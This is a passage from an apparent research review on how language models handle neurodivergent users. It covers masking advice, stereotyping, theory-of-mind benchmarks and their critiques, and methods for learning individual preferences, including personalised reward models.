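| Claude | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference, while the instructions cut the score by 44 per cent for Claude and 36 per cent for GPT. These are changes in average intensity, not in how often the models encouraged masking. (Gupta and Buryi elsewhere give the final scores as 0.29 and 0.40, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

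The instructions and the scoring rule covered nearly the same behaviour, so the drop mainly shows that the models followed the instructions. The result for the profile is more informative, because the models adapted their style to the user but still gave much the same advice about fitting in. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than one in every two answers.

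In one question, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave practical tips for behaving like a neurotypical person in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected the goal of acting normal and suggested ways to work out what the boss actually wanted. Many people would prefer the second answer because masking can be stressful. But the user had asked for the first, and the autistic workers in Jang and colleagues' study valued help with unspoken neurotypical rules. A blanket ban on such advice therefore also makes an assumption about what users want.

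No neurodivergent person rated the answers, and the two judges were the same kinds of model as the ones tested. The experiment was also smaller than its total of 576 answers suggests, because the control condition had no profile and its 192 answers came from only 48 distinct model-question pairs.

Some results are favourable. With the profile and instructions, the score for acknowledging the user's experience rose from 1.88 to 2.76 for Claude and from 1.70 to 3.31 for GPT. The judges found very little condescension, stereotyping or refusal to help in any condition. Their scores for these faults didn't agree reliably, but at least one judge would probably have noticed if the models had patronised users in most answers.

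Stereotyping can be hard to see in a single answer. Advising a user who says they are autistic to skip a party may be sensible, but it is suspicious if the same chatbot recommends the party to people who don't say they are autistic. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in 345,000 responses from six models. They turned 12 documented stereotypes about autism into requests for advice on choosing between two actions, and compared the answers with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Disclosing autism shifted the advice towards avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships.

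This is good evidence that the disclosure itself changed the advice. The changed advice wasn't necessarily worse for everyone, since some autistic people find parties exhausting and would be glad of permission to stay at home. But someone who wants more friends could be worse off for having mentioned autism. If autistic people's social plans vary as much as the tastes that Cahalan and colleagues measured, moving every autistic user's advice in one direction will often be wrong.

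Users who don't disclose that they are neurodivergent may therefore get advice that assumes they are neurotypical, while those who do may get advice based on a stereotype. The 11 autistic people interviewed by Wohn and colleagues recognised the risk of stereotyping, although people who disclose often hope for more personal advice.

### Autistic characters and autistic voices

Researchers have also examined how models portray autistic people in fiction. Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, had GPT-4o-mini play four college students with a group assignment due that afternoon. In each of 120 simulations, one student was autistic and the others knew it. After each conversation, the researchers asked the two characters involved how it had gone. The table gives the share of yes answers when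 an autistic and a non-autistic character had talked:

| Question | Non-autistic character | Autistic character |
|---|---|---|
| Did you treat the other differently because of their neurotype? | 77% | 39% |
| Did you have difficulties because of their neurotype? | 35% | 76% |

In the explanations, non-autistic characters checked on their autistic classmates, simplified ideas for them and took care to be patient. The autistic characters struggled with hints and noise, were grateful for the support and rated their treatment at 9.2 out of 10. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent, because the group's success depends on what everyone else does for them.

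In NDBench, a model could lose marks for telling the user to fit in, whereas in the simulations the non-autistic characters do most of the adapting. Many autistic people would welcome colleagues who explained things clearly. The problem is that the help goes mostly one way, and the model described no similar needs among the non-autistic students.

The difference in reported difficulty isn't clearly a bias. In Foster and colleagues' tower-building task, it was also the autistic people who reported lower rapport in mixed groups. The wording of the questions in the simulations mattered too. When the question didn't mention neurotype, non-autistic characters reported difficulties with autistic partners 58 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for non-autistic partners. When it asked about difficulties caused by autism, the figure for autistic partners fell to 35 per cent. The model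 may have been avoiding an answer that blamed autism. One small model also wrote every character, so the 120 simulations are repeated samples of its output.

A model that had learned only neurotypical ways of writing might struggle to write in an autistic voice. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*, asked models to rewrite 2,120 sentences, once as an autistic person writing to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person writing to other neurotypical people. Their main analysis covers 13,274 pairs of rewrites from seven fairly small models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters).

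The neurotypical versions kept slightly more of the original wording, by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two versions were equally close to the original in meaning, and both sounded more positive than the original, by nearly the same amount. Rizvi and colleagues read the gap in wording as a distortion specific to autistic voices. But the sentences came from AUTALIC, and some insult autistic people. When the original author wasn't autistic, changing more of the wording to create an autistic voice might be appropriate.

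The autistic and neurotypical rewrites of a sentence had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 means the same meaning. Rizvi and colleagues say that most models produced near-identical versions, which is a strong claim for that average. Some of the similarity came from models failing to do the task. Several wrote headings or described what they were about to do instead of rewriting the sentence, and an instruction to save the results as a spreadsheet may have encouraged this. Mistral NeMo's versions had a similarity of 0.86, yet it reportedly left the autistic version blank after a heading and properly paraphrased the neurotypical one, which shouldn't produce such a high score. The experiment shows that these models were bad at the task, but it is weak evidence about how a chatbot responds to an autistic user.

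### Judging myths and insults

A chatbot might also mislead people by repeating false beliefs about autism. In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) tested 178 people in Spain and three models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) on a list of 18 myths and 10 facts, two of which were repeats. They report an error rate of 36.2 per cent for the people and 44.8 per cent for the models, and conclude that the models spread more myths.

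The human figure doesn't match the paper's results for individual statements. On average, people agreed with 22 per cent of the myths and failed to agree with 28 per cent of the facts, an overall error rate of about 24 per cent. They agreed with an average of 37 per cent of all 26 distinct statements, true and false, which is much closer to the published figure. The calculation may have counted agreement with facts as error, in which case someone who answered everything correctly would have an error rate of 31 per cent.

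The comparison also scored people and models differently. A person who chose anything below "agree" counted as rejecting a myth, but a model's answer counted as a percentage, so a model that expressed 30 per cent agreement would add to the error rate while a person with the same doubts would not. The study is therefore not good evidence that the models know less about autism than people do. The models reportedly did well on myths that science has clearly refuted, such as the claim that screens cause autism, and worse on myths about empathy and school. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for the models on individual statements.

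Recognising insults depends more on context. *Beyond Keywords*, the study that used two autistic students' agreed labels, tested whether four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters could identify ableist sentences. The models relied heavily on particular words, and often flagged "aspie", an informal term derived from Asperger's syndrome, even when people used it about themselves. They tended to miss sentences that called autism a deficit or an illness, even after seeing 58 examples that people had labelled ableist. Telling a model to judge as someone with many autistic traits didn't help much either. A moderation system that worked this way could remove autistic people's own conversations and leave up remarks that many of them find demeaning.

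There were exceptions, such as when Gemma-2 correctly recognised a harmless figure of speech in a sentence that compared talking to neurotypical people to playing chess with a colour the writer couldn't see. The prompt asked for explanations of under five words, which leaves little room to discuss who is speaking or why, so *Beyond Keywords* may make the models' reasoning look cruder than it was. People also disagree about some of the labels, and a model that accepts clinical language may be following a medical convention that the annotators reject.

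Other mistakes came from a lack of insider knowledge. In the rewriting study, two autistic annotators recognised a sentence about "autism speak" as a question about the organisation Autism Speaks, but Mistral NeMo interpreted it as being about how autistic people talk. This example comes from a set of only 15 sentences, and a larger model might well identify the organisation.

### Training text, human preferences or the prompt

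A model could pick up neurotypical norms during pretraining, when developers train it to predict a huge amount of text. It could also pick them up when developers adjust it afterwards, often with a reward model built from human preferences, or from a system prompt, if whoever deploys the model writes one.

One of the Reddit users with ADHD blamed pretraining, reasoning that most AI systems learn from the internet, so their judgements reflect the majority's perspective. That is plausible, and a model trained on a lot of clinical writing might also treat "deficit" as a neutral word. But none of these studies traced an answer back to the training text or retrained a model on different text to see what changed.

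Of these studies, only NDBench varied the system prompt while keeping the model and question the same. It shows that instructions can reduce advice to mask, but they can't be the only cause of that advice, because both models gave some of it with no system prompt. In other studies, the prompt may have contributed. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4 to be conversational but "workplace appropriate", which is close to an instruction to use conventional office manners. Hall and colleagues' chatbot was instructed to act as a job coach.

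For *I Hadn't Thought About That*, Rizvi and colleagues interviewed 16 people who build human-like AI. Nearly all had overlooked what users might conclude about normal communication from how the systems behaved. The interviews suggest how neurotypical norms could enter a product without its designers noticing, but the study didn't measure any product's effect on users.

Rizvi and colleagues blame preference training for the failures in the rewriting study. They argue that models learn the majority's idea of acceptable language from human preferences, and that the failures depended on how developers had trained each model rather than on its size. But the models they compared also differ in their pretraining text and much else. One of their own results counts against the explanation. They tested two models that a developer had adjusted to be "uncensored", and only one, Dolphin Mistral, produced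 clearly different content for the two voices. Much of that content was invented and stereotyped. The other, Dolphin LLaMA3, failed in much the same way as the models with ordinary safety training.

Preference training could also explain some of what users like. Jang and colleagues credit it with making chatbots seem more socially aware and coherent, though they didn't test this either. None of these studies compares the same model before and after preference training, so none shows that reward modelling made answers more neurotypical, or more helpful to neurodivergent people.

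Researchers could test this directly by putting the same questions to one model at each stage of its training. Developers usually fine-tune a model on written examples before they use a reward model, so researchers would need a copy from between those two steps. If the answers clearly changed after preference training, researchers still wouldn't know whether the change came from the annotators' judgements or from how the reward model combined them. To separate these causes, they could train one reward model on neurodivergent annotators' choices and another on neurotypical annotators', then use each to train a copy of the same chatbot.

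## What do theory-of-mind tests show about a model's reading of different minds?

Researchers often test how well a language model understands people by giving it short stories and asking what the characters think, want or feel. Many of these stories, or the patterns for them, come from psychological studies of whether autistic people or psychiatric patients answered differently from everyone else. A high score therefore partly measures how closely a model's answers match those of those studies' comparison groups.

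### Where the tests came from

In the Sally-Anne task, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble. A child who says the box has answered from what they know instead of what Sally believes.

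Wimmer and Perner had published a similar puzzle for young children in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith applied the idea to autism in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). Of the 20 autistic children they tested, 16 answered wrongly, while 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome answered correctly. Because the children with Down syndrome did well, the researchers concluded that the autistic children had a specific deficit and not just a general learning difficulty. The claim soon grew into one about autistic people in general, but Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) points out that one in five of the autistic children had passed.

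Later tests used more complicated situations. Francesca Happé published the Strange Stories in 1994 as a harder test for autistic people who could pass false-belief tasks like Sally-Anne. Participants had to explain why a character said something that wasn't literally true, such as a white lie or a sarcastic remark. Corcoran, Mercer and Frith devised the hinting task in 1995 to study people with schizophrenia, who had to work out what a speaker was hinting at. The faux pas test, in which a character says something awkward without meaning to, began in 1998 as a test for adults with frontal lobe damage. A children's version for studying autism followed a year later.

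### The same tests for language models

Strachan and colleagues gave several of these tests to people and language models in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did better than people on hints and Strange Stories, but scored about 60 per cent on faux pas, where people scored about 90. For *ToMBench* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote 2,860 new questions for eight tasks, including all four described above, because models might have seen the published versions in training. GPT-4 answered 75 per cent correctly and 20 graduate students answered 85 per cent correctly, although GPT-4 did better than the students on false beliefs.

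Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, dating from November 2023, with published scores for neurotypical people. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on the faux pas test, compared with 95 per cent for neurotypical adults and 89 per cent for adults with milder autistic traits.

GPT-4 was also tested on the Social Stories Questionnaire, which asks people to pick out remarks that might upset someone. It scored 63 per cent in English and 67 per cent in German. Neurotypical women had averaged 70 per cent, neurotypical men 60 and men with Asperger syndrome 50. Neurotypical women and men differed by 10 points, as much as neurotypical men and men with Asperger syndrome did, so there is no single neurotypical score for a model to reach.

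Newer models do better. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CoMMET*, built 591 illustrated stories from a booklet of tasks that psychologists use with children. A model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. The table gives the percentage of stories answered correctly, first for stories that a model can understand from the text alone and then for stories that also require the pictures:

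| | Text is enough | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 48.4 |

Chen, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the adults they tested sometimes overthought the stories or missed details. The human scores come from a subset of the stories, and many are exact multiples of 12.5 per cent, which suggests that each category had few answers. Still, these results give little support to the claim that the best models understand such stories less well than people do.

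### Jill's curtains

Stone and Baron-Cohen's *Faux Pas Recognition Test* (1998) for adults includes a story about Jill, who has moved into a new flat and bought curtains for her bedroom. When she shows her best friend Lisa around and asks how she likes the room, Lisa says she doesn't like the curtains. The tester then asks, "Did anyone say something they shouldn't have said or something awkward?"

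The expected answer is yes. The tester then asks who said it, why they shouldn't have, why they did, whether Lisa knew that Jill had bought the curtains, and how Jill felt. Jill is fictional, so nobody can ask her how she felt. Stone and Baron-Cohen decided which answers count as correct, and in their scoring instructions they tell scorers to "use common sense".

A respondent who believes friends should give honest opinions when asked may answer no to the opening question because they think Lisa said nothing wrong. Under the scoring rule that Holl-Etten and colleagues used, they then lose all six points for the story, even if they know that Lisa didn't realise the curtains were new and that Jill was hurt. The ten faux pas stories are worth 60 points in total, so one such disagreement lowers the score by 10 percentage points, more than the gap of six percentage points between neurotypical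 adults and adults with autistic traits.

A person who prefers bluntness won't necessarily be marked wrong, because the question also covers remarks that are merely awkward, and someone who likes frankness can still know that most people would wince. Research on autistic people doesn't suggest a simple preference for bluntness. Autistic children in a 1999 study noticed fewer faux pas than other children, but Zalla and colleagues found in 2009 that autistic adults tended to report faux pas where the answer key had none. Perhaps people who have often given offence by accident learn to expect offence, though that is a guess.

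Stone and Baron-Cohen advise against reporting only an overall score, since separate scores show where a person is having trouble. On the curtains story, GPT-4 earned 50 of 60 points over ten runs in both English and German, the same score it would get by missing one question in every run. The published results give only a total for each story, so they don't show whether GPT-4 had trouble with what Lisa knew or with whether she should have spoken.

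### What the story settles and what convention settles

Predicting where Sally will look requires very little social knowledge. If she wants the marble and searches where she thinks it is, she will look in the basket, whether or not she makes eye contact or enjoys small talk. Autistic and neurotypical readers can both work this out from the story.

Questions about belief in the faux pas test are less clear-cut. In one story, Helen's husband tells Sarah to keep Helen's birthday party secret. Sarah later spills coffee on a dress and tells Helen she had planned to wear it to the party. The correct answer is that Sarah didn't remember the party was a surprise. This reading is natural only because readers assume that Sarah means well. The story doesn't rule out that she revealed the secret on purpose.

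GPT-4 struggled with this kind of question in Strachan and colleagues' test. It often recognised that a remark could offend but didn't state definitely that the speaker had forgotten, and the researchers marked such answers wrong. Accepting uncertain answers improved the score only a little, so cautious wording didn't fully explain the errors.

Other answers depend almost entirely on convention. In the Social Stories Questionnaire, Linda's old friend Kate visits after five years and remarks that Linda has more lines on her face. Linda replies lightly that it has been five years. The scoring key classes Kate's remark as a blatant example of something upsetting, although Linda gives no sign of being upset. "Yes" is a defensible answer because the question is whether the remark could have upset someone, but reaching it depends on knowing how people usually feel about wrinkles.

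Conventions also vary between countries. Holl-Etten and colleagues used a shortened form of a third test, the Story Comprehension Test. When members of the team had prepared the test for German participants, they dropped stories that didn't suit German culture, including one about queuing at British bus stops, rather than conclude that Germans were worse at understanding minds.

Even naming a feeling can be a matter of convention. In *ToMBench*, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him. The model has to choose what Mike probably feels, and the correct answer is proud. This item is in the category "typical emotional reactions", which is an accurate label. But non-autistic observers often got this kind of inference wrong when they watched silent clips of autistic teenagers. In a follow-up question, the model is told that Mike felt guilty and has to identify the reason, so the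 benchmark does allow for unusual reactions, but only after the model has been told about them.

Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote the questions themselves and answered one another's. When they disagreed, they discussed and revised the question to reach agreement, which they eventually did for 99.4 per cent of the material. This removes badly written questions, but it probably also removes situations that reasonable people interpret differently, as does keeping only the sentences whose labels everyone agrees on.

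Research on autistic adults supports separating mental states from conventions. Jolliffe and Baron-Cohen (1999), in *The Strange Stories Test*, found that autistic adults did worse than others of similar age and IQ. They could explain what characters said by attributing thoughts and feelings to them, but lost marks because they had difficulty choosing explanations that suited the context. *Judging meaning* found that autistic adults had difficulty with normative judgements about communication, which have an agreed right answer. It questions whether theory of mind explains this, because the pattern was similar for tests of grammar, and most group differences were fairly small.

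### Do the tests measure theory of mind in people?

Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) make the most detailed case against the tests in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*. They point out that deaf children, blind children, children with language impairments and children with fewer siblings are also more likely to fail false-belief tasks. Many autistic people pass them. In some of the studies they cite, vocabulary accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variation in scores, and a child who can't follow the question will fail even if they understand what Sally believes.

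They also report that famous results shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments. In an early study, autistic children had great difficulty putting pictures in order when the story depended on what a character intended. They scored 1.71 standard deviations below the comparison group, but the difference averaged 0.04 across later attempts to repeat the result. On the Strange Stories test, the difference fell from 1.70 to 0.23.

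Gernsbacher and Yergeau treat the remaining difference on Strange Stories as consistent with zero because their interval for it runs from 0.48 lower for autistic people to 0.02 higher. But this is a 99.9 per cent interval, much wider than the usual 95 per cent one. The same figures imply a 95 per cent interval from about 0.38 to 0.08 lower, and most psychologists would call that a small but real difference.

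Their evidence that the tests don't measure a single ability is stronger. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between scores on Strange Stories and scores on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes was only 0.09. If both measured theory of mind, people who did well on one should usually do well on the other. Many studies also found that scores didn't predict empathy or everyday social skills.

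In *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix distinguishes the strong claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind from the weaker claim that they often have difficulty with it. LaCroix argues that the strong claim can't explain autism and that flaws in the research undermine the weaker one. On this account, researchers have protected the theory by changing what would count as evidence against it, and their refusal to give it up makes the field pseudoscience. Gernsbacher and Yergeau give examples of such changes. When autistic adults passed a test, some researchers said the test wasn't subtle enough, and others said the adults had used language to "hack out" the answers.

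Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, who ran the 1985 study, and 13 colleagues replied to LaCroix in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'*. They argue that LaCroix ignores a "staggering number" of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and conclude that autistic people on average have degrees of disability in theory of mind. This is a weaker claim than Baron-Cohen's repeated earlier statements that "mindblindness" applies to everyone on the autistic spectrum, and it is compatible with many autistic people passing every test.

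The reply makes a good case that average scores differ, since even the replications its critics collected tend to show a difference. But pooling studies can't show why the scores differ. If most of the studies used tests that require good language skills or agreement with a convention, combining them gives a more precise average for tests of that kind. The older *Meta-Analyses Comparing Theory of Mind Abilities of Individuals with Autism*, by Yirmiya, Erel and colleagues, found impaired performance in people with intellectual disabilities as well as in autistic people. This supports the claim that scores differ but weakens the idea that the difference is specific to autism.

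The dispute also affects what we can conclude from a language model's score. Models are very good with language, so a test that depends heavily on vocabulary will overstate their theory of mind. And if a person's score on one test poorly predicts their score on another, a model's success at understanding hints is weak evidence that it can recognise feelings from a face.

### Passing without modelling minds

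Ma, Gao and Xu (2023), in *ToMChallenges*, propose that a valid test should require respondents to represent someone else's mental state and keep it separate from their own. The Sally-Anne task meets this requirement because the child knows where the marble is and Sally doesn't. Respondents can answer many questions about feelings and intentions without making that separation, because their own reaction may be the same as the character's.

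This gives neurotypical people an advantage on questions scored by convention. Someone who would be hurt by Lisa's remark can say how Jill feels by imagining being in her place, but someone who would welcome the remark has to set their own reaction aside and work out how a different kind of person would take it. The second person is more likely to get the question wrong, even though they are doing more of what the test is meant to measure.

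A language model could get many answers right by learning patterns in text, because in nearly all false-belief stories one character moves something while another is away. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 that small changes to the tests could mislead the models of the time. In one case, a transparent bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and a model said that someone looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. Ma, Gao and Xu reply that this question also tests knowledge about transparent bags and whether people trust labels, so the mistake might have had nothing to do with theory of mind.

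Answer keys can also allow shortcuts. In the part of the faux pas test that Strachan and colleagues focused on, the right answer was always that the speaker did not know or remember. A model that always answered no would get full marks regardless of the story. This may be how LLaMA2 did better than people on the faux pas test. It was the only test where LLaMA2 did so, as Cuzzolin (2026) notes in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*.

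Some newer models still make mistakes on these tests. In a *CoMMET* example, a girl asks her father for the big cookie. The picture shows that he can see only the small and medium ones, so he will think the medium one is the biggest and pack that. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the large one. When the prompt stated that he had packed the medium one, GPT-5.4 and others answered that the large one might be too big for a snack. This explanation ignores what the father could see, though it is a reasonable guess about parents in general.

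Cuzzolin writes that most researchers who have studied the question doubt that language models have a theory of mind. That doubt is harder to maintain for simple stories, where models have scored above 90 per cent. But a model that relies on what people usually do will be least reliable with people who behave differently, so the doubt matters most for them.

### What a high score leaves untested

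The characters in these tests know and want different things, but nearly all of them show what they want in the same way. One *CoMMET* story asks which of two snacks the respondent prefers, then says that Sam likes the other one better and asks which Sam will pick. The correct answer is the one Sam likes. The story tests whether a model understands that Sam's tastes can differ from its own stated preference, but not whether it understands someone like Daniel, whose inertia kept him from a drink he wanted.

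Many stories also state what a character saw, said or wanted. A real observer often has only a silence or a glance to interpret, and has to decide what it means for that particular person. Results on the text-only stories don't show how well a model would make that judgment.

Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should simulate them using its own way of thinking, as children seem to do. This default is sensible when minds are alike, but a model trained mostly on neurotypical people's text would start by treating an autistic stranger as neurotypical. It could still score very well on tests whose characters fit that assumption.

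Whether a neurotypical standard is appropriate depends on what the model is for. Holl-Etten and colleagues want to help autistic people interpret irony and faux pas, so their model needs to know how neurotypical people would take a remark. Some of the autistic people who used ChatGPT to explain unspoken rules wanted this kind of help. But a good score by that standard doesn't show that the model could explain an autistic employee's silence to a neurotypical manager.

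Holl-Etten and colleagues also regard hedging as a drawback, because they think autistic people benefit most from clear answers. Up to 42 per cent of GPT-4's faux pas answers contained a word such as "maybe", compared with about 6 per cent of people's answers on the Story Comprehension Test. A clear answer is more useful for a familiar situation, but "maybe" is often correct when a model has no information about how a particular person shows their feelings. Training the model to sound certain in such cases would make it more like the host who took a silence for a refusal.

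None of the benchmarks described here uses neurodivergent people's own accounts as the standard. The characters are invented, and their feelings come from researchers, test authors or answer keys. Chen, Jiang and colleagues warn against using scores on their benchmark as proof that a model can reliably infer people's feelings in settings such as hiring or healthcare.

Replacing the characters with a random sample of real people would include too few autistic people to affect a model's overall score. A useful test would include many more, and would score the model separately on autistic and non-autistic people. A natural starting point would be the recordings used in studies of empathic accuracy, which come with the speakers' own reports.

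## Can a method learn how a particular person's behaviour expresses what they want?

In the going-out example, a learner that knew how often the person got stuck could work out how much they value going out, even from evenings spent mostly at home. In practice, the learner doesn't have that number. Researchers have tried inferring such tendencies from behaviour, learning a separate reward function for each person, and asking people directly.

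### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treated a person's errors as unknowns to be inferred along with their preferences. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

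Their learner considers many possible people. Each has a set of likes, some beliefs about which places are open, a noise level and a discount rate k. Each also has a type. "Naive" people don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while "sophisticated" people do and plan around it. The learner works out how likely each possible person would be to take the observed path:

P(likes, beliefs, k, noise, type | path) ∝ P(path | likes, beliefs, k, noise, type) × P(likes, beliefs, k, noise, type)

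In one test, a simulated walker ate at a doughnut shop on two trips. On a third, it took a long detour around the shop and ate at a vegetarian café. An algorithm that treats all errors as noise infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' learner assigned a 59 per cent probability to the walker preferring the café, because the detour makes sense as a way to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 27 of them (54 per cent) chose the café, which is too close to an even split to show much. The comparison also tests the learner against the opinions of onlookers, who could make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues name finding a better standard as a priority.

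The learner can find only the biases that its designers list. The list includes steep discounting, so this approach might suit some people with ADHD, but it doesn't include inertia. Adding inertia wouldn't be enough by itself. If a person goes out on 26 per cent of evenings, they could be reluctant, valuing it at −1.02 and never getting stuck, or eager, valuing it at 2 but getting stuck on 70 per cent of evenings. Both explanations fit equally well, so if the learner knows only how often the person goes out, which one it favours depends on its starting probabilities.

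Suppose a favourite band is playing, which makes going out worth 1 more. The reluctant person would go out on 50 per cent of these evenings and the eager one on only 29 per cent, so a method that observed enough of them could tell the two people apart. But this requires knowing how much the band is worth to this person, and that a concert doesn't make it easier to get started. Higher stakes did make getting started easier for Naomi, who sent the recipe once her friend needed it the next day.

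### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes across small grids, then searched for the rewards that would make the network produce the observed routes. The simulated people included perfect planners, short-sighted ones, and over- and underconfident ones, with and without random noise. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it acted on what it had inferred:

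| Where the behaviour model came from | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | 3% |

The last row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. More surprisingly, the version with no starting assumption predicted behaviour best. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of perfect planners' moves in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. A developer choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

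Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for simulated people without random noise. For perfect planners, an exact calculation recovered 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned models recovered about 87 per cent. But across all the simulated people, the exact calculation averaged only 72 per cent, because it did very badly with some of the noisy planners.

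Both successful versions depend on conditions that may not hold for the people most at risk of being misread. One assumes the person is close to a perfect planner, but someone who stays in most evenings while wanting to go out isn't. The other needs 7,000 tasks with known rewards, which nobody could supply. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, but Daniel could use his phone while being unable to reach for a drink.

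More recent methods mostly model one bias or planning trait at a time. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) infers biases in what people attend to. Kim and colleagues inferred how far ahead drivers and pedestrians planned. They describe a 2024 method by Yao and others that estimates a discount rate for each person and a reward function that everyone shares. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that inferring a reward still requires an assumption about planning.

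Their own measures of individuals are shaky. In the road-crossing game, more anxious people varied their planning depth less (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for people's scores. In the driving game, a measure of how planning depth changed near another car gave inconsistent results when they retrained the model (agreement of 0.17 to 0.28, where 1 would be perfect), which makes it far too unreliable for deciding how to interpret one person's behaviour.

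### A reward function for each person

Reward modelling researchers have mostly worked on the separate problem that people want different things. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced VPL in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network takes a few of a user's comparisons and summarises them in a short list of numbers, z. A second network scores each answer using the answer and z, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into choice probabilities as usual.

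The researchers train the two networks together, so that z learns to encode information that helps predict a user's other choices. A new user answers two to eight survey questions, and the encoder turns the answers into a z without retraining. Because z is a range of possibilities rather than a single guess, the system can also choose the questions that would narrow it most. In a simulated navigation task, choosing questions this way halved the number needed.

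Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on comparisons by two invented kinds of user, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest. They kept only the pairs on which these users disagreed. An ordinary reward model predicted 50 per cent of choices correctly, no better than chance, and VPL predicted 75 per cent. With four kinds of user, the ordinary model predicted 53 per cent correctly and VPL 61 per cent.

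VPL still beat earlier methods after the researchers reversed a quarter of a user's survey answers at random, and longer surveys helped. This is encouraging for people who choose erratically, as many people with ADHD symptoms seem to. Reversing half the answers removed the advantage, because the answers then carried no information.

Later results are less impressive. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can "collapse": the scoring network learns to ignore z, so the system treats every user the same, whatever their survey answers. With four kinds of user, VPL collapsed at every setting they tried, and its accuracy was 57 per cent, the same as an ordinary reward model's.

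Kim and Kim prevented the collapse by pairing each user with an invented user who always makes the opposite choice, and training the encoder to give the users in each pair opposite codes. Accuracy rose to about 62 per cent. With two kinds of user, the gain was only about one percentage point.

How many answers a person must give depends on the method. For *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy on one set of chatbot comparisons was 60 per cent with one comparison per user, 65 with two and 73 with three, and a fourth didn't improve it. A person's data can also be too sparse to help. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), reward models trained separately for each user did worse on product reviews than a single model trained on everybody. Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that one 20-billion-parameter model did notably worse on personal preferences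 than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

These methods give each person their own reward function but keep the same rule for turning rewards into choices. Poddar and colleagues say they are concerned more with people whose preferences diverge than with people who choose irrationally. A personalised model trained on the evenings of the eager person who gets stuck would infer a value of −1.02 for that person in particular. That estimate would be wrong in the same way as before, and the developer might trust it more because it was personalised.

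### Who is served last

These methods need few answers from a new user because they have learned from earlier users how people tend to differ. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) makes this explicit. It learns a set of basic reward functions from existing users, then describes a new user by how much weight they put on each:

score = w₁ × basic reward 1 + w₂ × basic reward 2 + …

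If earlier users differed only in how much they liked detail and warmth, no choice of weights can represent a new user who cares about whether an answer states exactly what to do. If explicit answers also tend to be longer, the method will infer that this user likes detail and give them long answers that may still be vague. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyzes mathematically when the users in a dataset differ enough to reveal the directions of preference that matter.

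Someone with an uncommon preference is at a disadvantage even if the method can represent it. Suppose 99 users in 100 choose a hedged answer over a direct one 70 per cent of the time, and the hundredth chooses the direct one 70 per cent of the time. A system asks each user for eight comparisons, then writes in whichever style that user more probably prefers. It starts from odds of 99 to 1 in favour of hedged answers, so users who prefer them would get the right style without making any comparisons. It switches to direct answers only if a user chooses them at least seven times out of eight. About 26 per cent of the users who prefer direct answers will do so, and the other 74 per cent will keep getting hedged ones.

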